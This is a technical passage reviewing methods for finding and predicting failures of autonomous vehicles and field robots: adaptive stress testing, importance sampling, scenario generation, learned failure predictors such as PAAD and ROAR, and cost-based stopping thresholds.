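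Starting from recorded drives provides limited help because most driving is uneventful. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) reports that in 20% of the driving logs in Waymo's public collection, the recording car never moves, and in 30%, no other road user comes within 10 m of it.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing replaces the random draws with a learning program that tries to make the system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and applies it to ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The learning program, or *agent*, controls whatever the engineers would otherwise leave to chance, such as a pedestrian's steps or the error in a distance reading. It does not control the system being tested or need access to its internal workings.

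Lee and colleagues set up the search as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions made one step at a time. It has three main parts:

- The *state*, *s*, is everything in the simulator at one moment, including the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrians. If the simulator hides its state, the agent can use the list of past disturbances instead, because the same disturbances from the same start always produce the same run.
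- The *action*, *x*, is the disturbance that the agent applies at that step. The engineers supply a disturbance model, *p*(*x* | *s*), which gives the probability of each disturbance in the real world.
- The *reward*, *R*, is the number that the agent tries to make as large as possible over the whole run.

The reward takes one of three values:

*R* = *R*ᴇ if the run ends in a failure
*R* = −*d* if the run ends without a failure
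*R* = log *p*(*x* | *s*) at every other step

Here *R*ᴇ is zero or a positive constant, and *d* is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure. The reward uses logarithms because the agent adds up its rewards, while the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Since log *a* + log *b* = log *ab*, the path with the largest sum of logarithms is also the most probable path.

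Suppose two paths of three steps each end with a car hitting a pedestrian. On the first, the pedestrian makes three slightly odd movements. On the second, the car's sensor makes one large error and everything else is ordinary. On a third path, nothing unusual happens and the car stops.

| Path | Probability of each step | Probability of the path | Sum of natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three odd movements, crash | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
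| One large sensor error, crash | 0.005, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.00405 | −5.51 |
| Ordinary steps, no crash | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.32 |

The agent chooses the path with the sensor error over the one with the odd movements because −5.51 is larger than −6.91. The sensor-error path is about four times as likely, even though it includes an event twenty times rarer than anything on the other path. An engineer who ranked crashes by their rarest event would put these two in the wrong order.

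The penalty for ending without a failure has to be large. If the car stops 2 m from the pedestrian and the penalty is only 2, the uneventful path scores −2.32, which is higher than either crash, so the agent learns not to cause crashes. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) therefore subtracts 10,000, plus 1,000 for each unit of distance between the car and the pedestrian. The distance term helps early in training, when the agent has not yet caused a collision, because it penalizes near misses less than wide ones.

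Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the disturbances it has tried. It returns most often to promising branches but gives a bonus to branches it has seldom visited. In 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, it found 18 in which they came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In a comparison at equal computing time, random simulation found none. With three aircraft, the search found cases in which the collision avoidance system, ACAS X, directed all three to climb at the same rate. The system's developers already knew of this problem, which is good evidence that the method finds real faults.

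### The pedestrian crossing

Koren and colleagues applied the method to driving in a deliberately simple scene. A car approaches a crosswalk at 25 mph on an empty two-lane road. It uses a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following traffic at a safe distance, which treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. Pedestrians walk at 1.4 m per second. At each step, the agent chooses six numbers per pedestrian, two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The disturbance model is a bell curve centred on zero, so on average a pedestrian walks straight on and the sensors are accurate.

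Researchers compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances. A path reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Starting position | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: path reward | Neural network: simulator steps | Neural network: path reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the centre of the near lane | 491 million | −131 | 800,000 | −62 |
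| One pedestrian, 4 m from it | 1.85 million | −38 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

The neural network found a more likely collision than tree search every time. Koren and colleagues also write that it needed less than 1% of the simulator steps, but in the second scenario it needed 43%. Their method of counting also favours the network, because they averaged the steps over 100 runs of tree search and then multiplied by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. A single run of tree search in the second scenario took about 18,500 steps, compared with the network's 800,000. In the other two scenarios, the network needed fewer steps than a single run of tree search, by factors of about 6 and 16.

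The second scenario also produced the only collision that was the car's fault. The pedestrian did almost nothing unusual. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, so it had too little time to brake. Koren and colleagues suggest extending its sensing beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and a designer can learn very little from those collisions.

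The reward used by Koren and colleagues can favor one large disturbance over several small ones that are more likely. Instead of using log *p*, they gave each step a penalty of log(1 + *M*), where *M* measures how far the disturbance lies from its expected value. For a single disturbance, *M* is the number of standard deviations. Three disturbances of one standard deviation each add up to a penalty of 2.08, while one disturbance of three standard deviations has a penalty of only 1.39. Under the bell curve they assumed, the three small disturbances are about 20 times as likely. Later versions use *M* itself as the penalty, which makes the two totals equal but still doesn't match the true likelihood.

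Another drawback was that each search began from one fixed starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained one network on a range of starting positions and speeds, which they divided into 32 regions. Starting only from the centre of each region, the network found collisions in 25 regions and tree search found them in 21. When the network could try many starts within each region, it found collisions in all 32. The most likely collision did not start at any of the centres, so a designer who tested only those points would have missed it.

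### Unavoidable crashes and repeated ones

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, including Driggs-Campbell, 2019) aims to correct two faults in adaptive stress testing. The search tended to find crashes that no car could have avoided, such as a pedestrian running into a stationary vehicle, and it kept finding the same type of crash.

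To address the first fault, Corso and colleagues added a test of blame based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules. The rules define a minimum safe distance from both parties' speeds, their response time and how hard they can brake. With the values in this experiment, a car at 25 mph needs about 9 m to stop for a stationary obstacle. Once the distance is too short both lengthwise and sideways, each party must respond as the rules prescribe, for instance by braking at or above a minimum rate. The researchers counted a collision as a failure only if the car had responded improperly in more than a chosen share of the time steps. They also replaced the distance in the end penalty with a term based on the share of time steps with improper responses.

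In 1,000 runs sampled from each trained agent, the car was blameless in the most common type of collision when the search used the original reward. In a typical case from that search, a pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car. With the new reward, the car had behaved improperly in every recorded collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors led it to drive straight at a pedestrian without stopping.

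To address the second fault, they gave the agent a larger reward for reaching a failure if the path differed from those of the failures it had already found. To measure this difference, the program cuts each path into the same number of segments, finds the centre of each segment, and averages the distances between matching centres on two paths. They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians, with each search set to find 25 failures.

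| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for novelty |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian came too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The car came too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car came too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Finding ten useful failures instead of none is a clear improvement, but the pedestrian still caused most failures because Corso and colleagues tested the two changes separately and left combining them to later work. Rewarding the agent for novelty also has a drawback, because the agent no longer looks only for the most likely failure.

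The blame rule discards collisions caused by others, so it could easily discard one like the Mountain View crash, where the other driver was legally at fault but the Waymo prototype's creeping played a part. Engineers would do better to keep such cases in a separate list than to delete them.

*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) uses human judgement where a probability is hard to write down. Its agent controls the eight vehicles nearest to the car on a simulated highway, and each can change lane left or right, accelerate, brake or carry on. That gives 390,625 combinations at every step, and drivers react to one another, so it is hard to estimate how likely each combination is. People therefore labelled individual moments as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learned to predict their labels. The agent received a larger reward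 for reaching moments that the network rated as dangerous. When the network was unsure, the reward relied more on the distance to the car ahead.

In one of two setups, the median share of unsafe time steps in the failures rose from 21% with the distance alone to 32%. The formal driving rules, rather than the human labels, determined which steps counted as unsafe, so the agent was not simply scoring well on its own reward. But this reward contains no probabilities, so the failures it leads to may be very unlikely.

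### One failure, many kinds or a probability

How to search a simulation for failures depends on what the results will be used for. A designer who wants something to repair needs only one failure, preferably a likely one. Someone planning a year of engineering work needs to know the different kinds of failure, and a regulator deciding whether to allow a vehicle on the road wants the probability of failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding any failure, finding the most likely one and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks.

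The truck experiment shows how much the results can differ. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs, at a computing cost of about two cents per collision. The rate is high because the agent had learned how to defeat the truck, so it doesn't show that the truck is dangerous. Most of these collisions also followed a similar pattern. Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which is designed to find varied failures. It starts with random sequences of sensor errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model on those, and repeats. Only 3.1% of its test runs ended in a collision, at 52 cents per collision, but the collisions were more varied and far more likely under the disturbance model. Four of the nine collisions were beyond the truck's braking ability, and the other five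 were failures of the planner.

Neither percentage is the probability of a crash. To estimate that, engineers can use *importance sampling*, which makes dangerous events more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(*x*) be the real probability of a sequence of disturbances and *q*(*x*) the probability with which the simulator draws it. After *N* runs, the estimate is:

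P̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *F*(*x*ᵢ) · *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

*F*(*x*ᵢ) equals 1 if run *i* failed and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a sensor glitch occurs in one real drive out of 1,000, and engineers put it into half of their 1,000 simulated drives. If 200 of the drives with the glitch crash and none of the others do, each crash counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the estimated crash probability is 200 × 0.002/1,000, or 4 in 10,000. In 1,000 randomly simulated drives, the glitch would have occurred about once.

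The method works only if *q* gives some probability to every kind of failure. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that importance sampling can fail when the simulator's draws do not cover the target well. If the truck can also crash on an icy bridge and *q* never produces ice, the estimate leaves those crashes out, and a reader cannot tell from the result that they are missing. An agent that keeps finding one type of failure is therefore a poor source for *q*.

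O'Kelly and colleagues applied importance sampling to a simulation of six cars on a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They trained models of the other drivers on recorded traffic, then repeatedly shifted the simulation towards its most dangerous runs. In the shifted simulation, other cars boxed in the test car, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random simulation.

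The gain in precision was sometimes smaller. For one very rare event, 100,000 random runs gave an estimate of 20 ± 14 per million, and 100,000 shifted runs gave 19.8 ± 8.9. Random simulation would have needed about two and a half times as many runs to match that precision. The shifted simulation also produced many sideswipes because of how the researchers measured danger. They calculated the time to collision from the centre of the car, which made sideswipes score as worse than head-on or rear-end crashes.

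### Scenarios from logs, traffic models and language models

In the crosswalk tests, engineers placed every pedestrian by hand. Recent methods use programs to generate the scenes. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* focuses on the starting positions, since a run that begins with an empty road rarely becomes dangerous. Its method, AdvScene, trains a generative model to produce realistic starting scenes, then uses reinforcement learning to favour those that cause problems for a particular driving system. *Dynasto* (2026) combines a learned adversary, which controls how other road users behave during the run, with an evolutionary search over the starting conditions.

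*RiskFlow* (2026) steers a trained traffic model towards dangerous situations as it generates a scenario, so engineers can change what they are looking for without retraining the model. *PCASim* (2026) generates scenarios from a written prompt and adds the best ones to a collection.

Language models can also propose scenarios directly. *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model an existing scenario and its test result, asks for a harder one, runs that, and feeds the result back. The model handles large changes well but is poor at small ones, because when asked for a number between 0 and 100 it tends to choose a round value such as 50, while the failure might occur only at 51.7. The method therefore switches between the language model and small random changes, depending on how promising the scenario looks. Xu and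 colleagues report finding more failures than earlier methods did on five benchmarks.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses language models more narrowly, to draft specifications in a formal language for statements about time, such as "the gap to the pedestrian always exceeds half a metre". A program then generates dangerous scenarios from these specifications. An engineer can read and correct a formula much more easily than the weights of a neural network.

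These methods make it easier to generate varied, believable scenes. Engineers still need a disturbance model to estimate how often each scene would occur, so they can decide which failures to repair first.

### From the simulator to the road

A search finds failures of a simulated system, which leaves out parts of the real one. Warner and colleagues changed the reported position of the other vehicle and bypassed the software that detects vehicles in the sensor data. A search that only shifts positions cannot make an object vanish from the software's view, as the bus did in Munich. Warner and colleagues did not explore how well their simulated failures carry over to real trucks. Engineers can check the likeliest failures by re-enacting them on a closed track with dummy vehicles, but that takes time, and a failure that doesn't recur there may depend on a sensor error that nobody can produce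 on demand.

The disturbance model can mislead even when the simulator is accurate. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different moments are independent. Suppose a loose bracket tilts a sensor and shifts every reading sideways for 20 steps. If each shift has probability 0.1, the model gives the whole sequence probability 10⁻²⁰, and the search will rank it near the bottom even though a single fault caused all 20 errors. The model can also overstate how likely a failure is. Some of the aircraft encounters depended on sudden manoeuvres that Lee and colleagues consider even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that the simulator left out.

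Warner and colleagues treat their model of sensor error as an upper limit, so they don't have to measure real errors. If the truck's sensors meet the stated accuracy, the truck should be at least as safe as in the simulation. This is a sensible way to test against a specification, but it assumes that real errors follow the modelled pattern over time, and errors caused by the loose bracket would not.

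A search that finds no failures does not prove that none remain. Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of their 100 two-aircraft encounters, and they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) acknowledge in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the agent can settle on a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall. The results also depend heavily on the agent's settings. Warner and colleagues tuned their agent on the same truck in the same scenario, varying the learning rate, which controls how quickly the network changes. One rate produced collisions in 96% of runs, while a rate about three times higher produced them in 3%. A company that reports finding no failures should therefore also report how hard it searched and show that the same search can find a fault planted by engineers.

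For a robot that drives under the crop canopy, the main obstacle to this kind of search is the disturbance model. Engineers can count the missing plants in real rows and let an agent decide where the gaps fall, which would suit tests of a robot that tends to turn into the wrong row. Leaves are harder to model because they bend when the robot touches them and hang differently after rain, and no public record of their movements compares with the traffic data from Interstate 80. An engineer would have to guess how likely each arrangement of leaves is, and the search would rank the robot's failures according to that guess.

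## Predicting a failure before it happens

A search in simulation will not find every failure, so some will begin in the field or on the road. Software or a person can prevent these only if a warning comes in time.

Many warning systems react to a failure that is already under way. They compare the current speed, motor torque and laser distances with readings from successful runs and raise an alarm when the pattern differs. Ji and colleagues' 2020 detector for the TerraSentia farm robot worked this way. By the time the alarm sounds, the robot may already have hit the crop row. In 2022, Ji and colleagues pointed out that this delay can leave the robot damaged or stuck without help.

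To warn earlier, a predictor needs the robot's planned path. TerraSentia's controller always has a plan for roughly the next three seconds. A clear view down the row suggests the robot is safe if the plan runs straight ahead, but not if the controller has misjudged the direction of the row and plans a left turn. The 2022 predictor, PAAD (short for "proactive anomaly detection"), scores the plan against the view.

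### How PAAD works

PAAD has three inputs: a colour camera image of 240 by 320 pixels, the laser scan and the planned path. A program draws the path as a curve on a blank image, in the position where it would appear in the camera image. Earlier networks used the control commands (forward speed and rate of turn) instead of the path. In a field, wheel grip changes from moment to moment, so the commands vary a lot even when the robot drives normally. This makes it hard for a network to distinguish dangerous commands from noise.

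Separate networks reduce each input to a short list of numbers, called features:

- The camera network had already learned to estimate the robot's heading and its position in the row. Ji and colleagues kept that part fixed, so the failure data only had to train the later layers.
- The laser network compresses the 1,081 distances to 64 numbers. During training, a second network tries to rebuild the scan from them, which pushes the first to keep the information that matters. The robot doesn't need the second network in operation.
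- The path network reads the drawing of the path, without the part above the horizon, which is always black.

PAAD then combines the camera and laser features using *attention*, a calculation that lets a network weight its inputs differently from moment to moment. If a leaf covers the camera but not the laser, the laser should count for more. The last layers combine the result with the path features and produce ten probabilities of failure, one for each point on the path. For a path that reaches the stalks after 1.2 m, a perfect predictor would give values near 0 for the first six points and near 1 for the rest.

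Training requires the right answer for each of these points, and ordinary test drives provide it because each human reset marks a failure. Ji and colleagues used tests of a laser-based navigation system in corn fields from September and October 2020. They used the plans from the three seconds before each failure as examples of plans that end badly, so nobody had to stage a crash or label images by hand.

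These labels take little effort to produce, but they are imperfect. They record what the robot later did, and the controller keeps replanning. If the controller plans a bad path and corrects it half a second later, the bad path is labeled normal.

### Scoring a predictor

The recordings cover 4.1 km of driving. Ji and colleagues trained PAAD on 29,292 moments from five days and tested it on 6,869 moments from two other days. Successive images from one drive are almost identical, so a random split would have tested the network on near-copies of its training data. Of the test moments, 689 were anomalous. One failure makes all ten plans leading up to it anomalous, so the 689 moments probably come from fewer than 70 separate failures.

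A predictor that never gave a warning would be right about 90% of the test moments, so plain accuracy is a poor measure. Researchers use these instead:

*Precision* (P) = correct warnings / all warnings
*Recall* (R) = correct warnings / all failures
*F1* = 2PR / (P + R)

False alarms, which are warnings when no failure was coming, lower precision, and failures that come without a warning lower recall. F1 is high only if both are high, but a low F1 doesn't show which one is low. PAAD's F1 of 0.645 could mean that it caught about 70% of failures and about 60% of its warnings were right, or the reverse. A supervisor who has to walk to the robot at every warning would make more unnecessary trips in the first case.

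F1 also depends on the probability threshold for giving a warning, which is 0.5 here. Raising this threshold usually improves precision and reduces recall. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it measures the predictor's performance without fixing a threshold. A perfect predictor scores 1, while random guessing scores about the share of failures in the data, at most 0.1 in this test.

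| Network | Sensors | Planned motion given as | F1 | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | Camera | Commands | 0.535 | 0.699 |
| Cui et al. | Camera | Commands | 0.575 | 0.747 |
| NMFNet | Camera and laser | Commands | 0.565 | 0.755 |
| PAAD, laser only | Laser | Drawn path | 0.524 | 0.674 |
| PAAD, camera only | Camera | Drawn path | 0.570 | 0.778 |
| PAAD without attention | Both | Drawn path | 0.594 | 0.790 |
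| PAAD without rebuilding the scan | Both | Drawn path | 0.622 | 0.800 |
| PAAD, path drawn from above | Both | Drawn path | 0.638 | 0.797 |
| PAAD | Both | Drawn path | 0.645 | 0.828 |

The first three networks are baselines from earlier work, and CNN-LSTM comes from the outdoor navigation projects LaND and BADGR. Using only a camera, PAAD had a larger area than NMFNet, which also uses the laser. This suggests that the form of the planned motion matters more than the second sensor. In another test, Ji and colleagues paired a clear image with several motions. PAAD's predictions changed with the path, but the three baselines predicted normal driving every time, even for motions that led into the crop.

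None of the variants in the table removes the planned path altogether. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a predictor for robot arms that also scores a proposed motion before the robot makes it. The metric combines accuracy and earliness, and a system that never warns gets 0.5. The predictor scored 0.683 with the proposed motion and 0.520 when retrained without it. Without retraining, it scored 0.618 when given a motion from a different attempt at the same task. Much of the predictor's information therefore comes from the planned motion, at least for robot arms.

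### Remembering the row behind a leaf

PAAD predicts failures from current sensor readings alone. If low leaves cover both the camera and the laser, those readings can't show that the row is clear, and PAAD may predict a collision even if the row was clear a second earlier. *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection* (Schreiber, Ji and colleagues, 2023) introduced ROAR, which adds a memory of earlier readings to the predictor.

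ROAR passes a list of numbers, its *state*, from each time step to the next. Two small networks also estimate how likely it is that something is blocking the camera or the laser. To train them, Schreiber and colleagues labelled the laser as blocked when the median distance across its central 215 degrees fell below 0.3 m. They labelled the camera as blocked when the image was blurred and uniform, then corrected the camera labels by hand because sun glare sometimes caused errors. An attention mechanism combines the state with the features of the camera, laser and path. The blockage estimates affect the weight given to the state, so that ROAR can rely on it mainly when the sensors are blocked.

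In one recorded sequence, leaves covered both sensors while the path was clear. PAAD wrongly predicted a failure, and ROAR did not, except when the researchers erased its state. When they artificially blocked both sensors for longer, ROAR's predicted risk rose with time. This is reasonable, since the last clear view becomes less informative as the robot drives on.

Over the whole test set, the gain was small. Schreiber and colleagues trained each network five times from different random starting values. This table compares their areas under the precision–recall curve with those in the PAAD paper:

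| Network | PAAD paper | Mean of five runs | Best of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM | 0.699 | 0.568 | 0.577 |
| NMFNet | 0.755 | 0.655 | 0.717 |
| PAAD | 0.828 | 0.790 | 0.817 |
| ROAR | – | 0.800 | 0.834 |

ROAR's mean score is 0.010 above PAAD's, but below the 0.828 that Ji and colleagues originally reported for PAAD. The test labels differ slightly, with 696 anomalous moments instead of 689, but this is unlikely to explain much. Retraining alone seems to change the scores by far more than 0.010. Some of PAAD's design choices call for the same caution, because rebuilding the laser scan and drawing the path from the camera's viewpoint each added about 0.03, roughly the difference between PAAD's average run and its best one.

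ROAR's mean F1 rose more clearly, from 0.604 to 0.639. The memory and the blockage estimates also seem to help only when combined, because ROAR scored 0.766 without the memory and 0.762 without the estimates, both below PAAD, which has neither. An average over all moments may understate a benefit that is limited to brief blockages. Schreiber and colleagues illustrate that benefit with examples but don't count the false alarms during blockages. The memory adds almost no computing time, since both networks take about 5 milliseconds per prediction.

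Crop robots still fail often enough to provide data for learning. In 2026, Tommaselli and colleagues drove their robot through harvested corn 12 times and counted an average of 4.8 collisions per run. Their system plans paths and doesn't predict failures, but a person reset the robot after each collision, so the logs could provide the kind of labels that PAAD uses. According to *Do You Know the Way?*, a 2025 paper on robots in rough terrain, researchers had not also used such predictors to choose paths because scoring many candidate paths takes too much computing.

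### Predicting disengagements on the road

Test drives of autonomous cars supply labels in the same way. For the doctoral thesis *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Technical University of Munich, 2022), Kuhn used six months of recordings from BMW's development cars. The recordings contained 2,549 disengagements, some started by the safety driver and some by the car. Kuhn took the ten seconds before each disengagement and added an equal number of ten-second stretches of undisturbed driving.

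Three networks learned to tell the two kinds of stretch apart. The one that used the car's speed, steering angle, accelerations and rate of turn was right 78.8% of the time, the one that used planned paths 79.6%, and the one that used camera images 85.1%. Averaging their probabilities raised the accuracy to 89.1%. Planned paths were more useful than the car's motion until about three seconds before a disengagement, when the motion became slightly more useful. This makes sense because trouble appears in the plan before the car starts to brake or swerve.

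Seven seconds ahead, the combined predictor caught over 86% of disengagements, with a false positive rate below 15%. The *false positive rate* is the share of normal stretches that trigger a warning. The result sounds nearly ready for use, but half of Kuhn's stretches ended in a disengagement, and on a real road very few do. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use Bayes' rule to calculate how often a warning is right:

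P(failure | warning) = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*f*)

Here π is the share of stretches that end in a failure, *R* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. With *R* = 0.86 and *f* = 0.15, 85% of warnings are right if π is one half, but only about 5% are if π is one in 100. If the Munich van from the disengagement study averaged 30 km/h, about one in 100 of its stretches would have ended in a failure.

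Some disengagements are unnecessary, so a network trained on them partly learns to predict when safety drivers get nervous. Because most randomly chosen driving is easy, the network may also learn to recognise difficult junctions rather than the car's mistakes.

Kuhn describes an alternative in which Fridman and colleagues ran a second steering network alongside Tesla's Autopilot and measured how far the two disagreed. With a suitable threshold, the disagreement predicted Autopilot's disengagements five seconds ahead with about 90% accuracy. The method requires two good steering systems that make different mistakes, and two good systems may make the same ones.

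### Warnings from inside a robot's policy

PAAD and ROAR run separately from the navigation software and evaluate its plans. Much of the recent research concerns robot arms controlled by a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. This network is the robot's *policy*, the rule that maps what it senses to what it does. A small added network, called a *probe*, can use the policy's internal numbers to estimate the risk of failure as the policy runs. The 2025 method SAFE does this, and several 2026 papers build on it.

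Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, address the problem that a probe's warnings become unreliable when the robot's surroundings change. Like SAFE, their method sets the warning threshold with *conformal prediction*, which works as follows:

1. Run the robot on tasks that it completes successfully, and record the risk score at each time step.
2. Calculate the average score for each time step.
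3. For each of a further set of successful runs, find the largest amount by which its score exceeds that average.
4. Choose a margin that covers, say, 90% of these amounts, and add it to the average.

The threshold varies over time because some parts of a task look riskier than others even when all goes well. With a 90% margin, about 10% of successful runs should cause a false alarm, but only if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. SAFECAST therefore trains the probe and sets the threshold partly on runs that the researchers deliberately altered, for instance by putting extra objects on the table or rewording the instruction.

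The altered runs improved F1 in all four tests. On a real robot, F1 rose from 0.748 with SAFE to 0.805 for the policy π0-FAST, and from 0.409 to 0.541 for π0. A monitor that always predicts failure would have scored 0.732 on the π0 test. Such a monitor is useless because it stops every run, but it scores well because more than half of the test runs failed and F1 does not count successful runs correctly left alone. Even so, 0.541 is a weak result. Rajaprakash and colleagues had at most 23 successful real runs for setting π0's thresholds, which is very few for estimating a 90% margin. They acknowledge that SAFECAST does not restore the statistical guarantee when conditions change in ways that the altered runs did not cover.

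SAFE and SAFECAST limit false alarms but not missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues limit both and count a warning only if it comes by the *onset* of the failure, the moment when the robot makes an obvious mistake or needs help. They train their probe only on the part of a failed run before the onset, because the part afterwards shows a failure that has already happened and is of little use for predicting one. If no threshold meets both limits, their method gives none. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the limits, and an engineer can then see before deployment that the predictor is not good enough. When the method gave a threshold, both limits always held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of those runs.

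### Failures that nobody has recorded

PAAD, ROAR, Kuhn's predictor and the probes all learn from recorded failures. Schreiber and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs failure labels. A car maker could train a predictor on thousands of disengagements and still have no example of a police officer disappearing behind crossing traffic. Old records also become less useful after repairs, because the machine that failed has since changed.

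Podolinsky and colleagues measured how much worse failure prediction gets in new situations. They scored early detection from 0 to 100, and random alarms would score about 20 at most. In simulation, their probe scored 68 on tasks it was trained on and 39 on tasks that needed an unfamiliar skill. SAFE's score fell from 63 to 30. On a real robot, their probe scored 48 on familiar tasks and 26 on a new one, which is only slightly better than chance.

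The alternative is a detector that learns only from normal operation. The simplest version, in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), compares each camera image with all the images from normal runs and raises an alarm if even the closest one is too different. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) estimates how much of its task a robot has completed and warns when it falls behind the usual pace. On a real robot, this method separated successes from failures better than SAFE, without using failure labels. It did worse on a task with coffee beans, where a failure changes only a small part of the image.

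A recent farm robot uses the same principle. Grillon, a rover that weeds a strip 3 m wide at 1.2 m per second, carries its safety lidar 80 cm above the ground so that the crop doesn't trigger it, but the lidar can't detect anything lower. Biardeau, Capelle-Laizé and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers*, explain that camera systems trained on labelled obstacles recognise people and branches but perform poorly on objects missing from their training data. They train their network only on pictures of normal fields. It compresses and rebuilds each picture, using the preceding frames to allow for the rover's movement, and an obstacle shows up as a patch that it rebuilds badly.

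On rapeseed, the system rated a randomly chosen picture with an obstacle as more abnormal than one without 97.3% of the time. A lighter version processes each picture in 14 milliseconds, during which the rover travels less than 2 cm. But the network doesn't receive the planned path, so it can't distinguish an obstacle in the rover's path from one the rover will pass safely.

Detectors of this kind tend to give too many false alarms. *Do You Know the Way?* notes that they can mark new but passable ground as impassable. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) try to reduce false alarms by building the detector into the navigation policy. They train the policy to keep only the image information it needs for steering, so that an unusual picture on a wall should matter less than an unusual object in the way. The policy learned from 30 hours of successful driving, and with InFeR a robot completed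 a difficult 300 m route, partly outdoors, without human help. One version still raised alarms too early at ordinary chairs and tables.

Liu and colleagues compared both approaches on the same runs. Their score averages the share of successful runs without an alarm and how much of a failed run was left when the alarm came. The table gives the best result among three methods that learn from successful runs, the best result for SAFE, and the result for ReAP. SAFE and ReAP learn from both successes and failures.

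| Test | Successes only | SAFE | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, OpenVLA policy | 0.584 | 0.622 | 0.701 |
| Simulation, π0 policy | 0.751 | 0.758 | 0.780 |
| Simulation, π0.5 policy | 0.667 | 0.589 | 0.701 |
| Simulation, Fast-WAM policy | 0.545 | 0.578 | 0.651 |
| Real robot, folding cloth | 0.566 | 0.624 | 0.603 |
| Real robot, stacking plates | 0.754 | 0.801 | 0.818 |
| Real robot, picking up cubes | 0.668 | 0.572 | 0.718 |

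Failure data helped in most cases, but in two of the seven tests a method that used no failure data beat SAFE by a wide margin. The comparison also favours failure data, because on the real robot the training failures came from the same three tasks as the test. A farm robot or autonomous vehicle may fail in a way that its training data doesn't cover.

An engineer can run both kinds of detector and raise an alarm when either one does, but this also combines their false alarms. ReAP does this with one detector for the current image and one for the proposed motion. The combination gave earlier warnings in all four simulated tests. With the π0.5 policy, however, its accuracy, averaged equally between failed and successful runs, was 0.785, compared with 0.795 for the image detector alone. The drop must come from extra false alarms, because adding a second detector can only add alarms.

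## Choosing how cautiously to act when failure is near

A warning is useful only if the machine responds to it, but every response has a drawback. A crop robot that stops at every warning rarely crashes but gets little done, and a taxi that does the same leaves its passengers sitting in traffic. Engineers therefore have to decide how likely a failure must be before the machine interrupts its work.

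### When to stop

Suppose a failure predictor gives a probability *p* that the current plan will end in failure. Let C_fail be the cost of a failure and C_stop the cost of a needless stop, and assume that stopping always prevents the failure. The expected cost of each choice is:

Carry on: *p* × C_fail
Stop: (1 − *p*) × C_stop

Stopping is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × C_stop is less than *p* × C_fail. Rearranging gives the rule:

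Stop if *p* > C_stop / (C_stop + C_fail)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general formula for the probability threshold in any choice between two actions. If a failure is 30 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop when the probability of failure exceeds 1/31, or about 0.03. The usual threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two are equally bad, which is unlikely for a robot that can snap a corn stalk and even less likely for a car.

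The rule assigns no cost to a stop that turns out to have been necessary. Elkan warns against this with the example of a bank. Refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid it, so both cases should carry the same cost. A robot likewise loses a minute whether or not its stop was needed. If every stop costs C_stop, the threshold becomes C_stop / C_fail, or 1/30. The change in the threshold is trivial here, but it grows as the two costs get closer.

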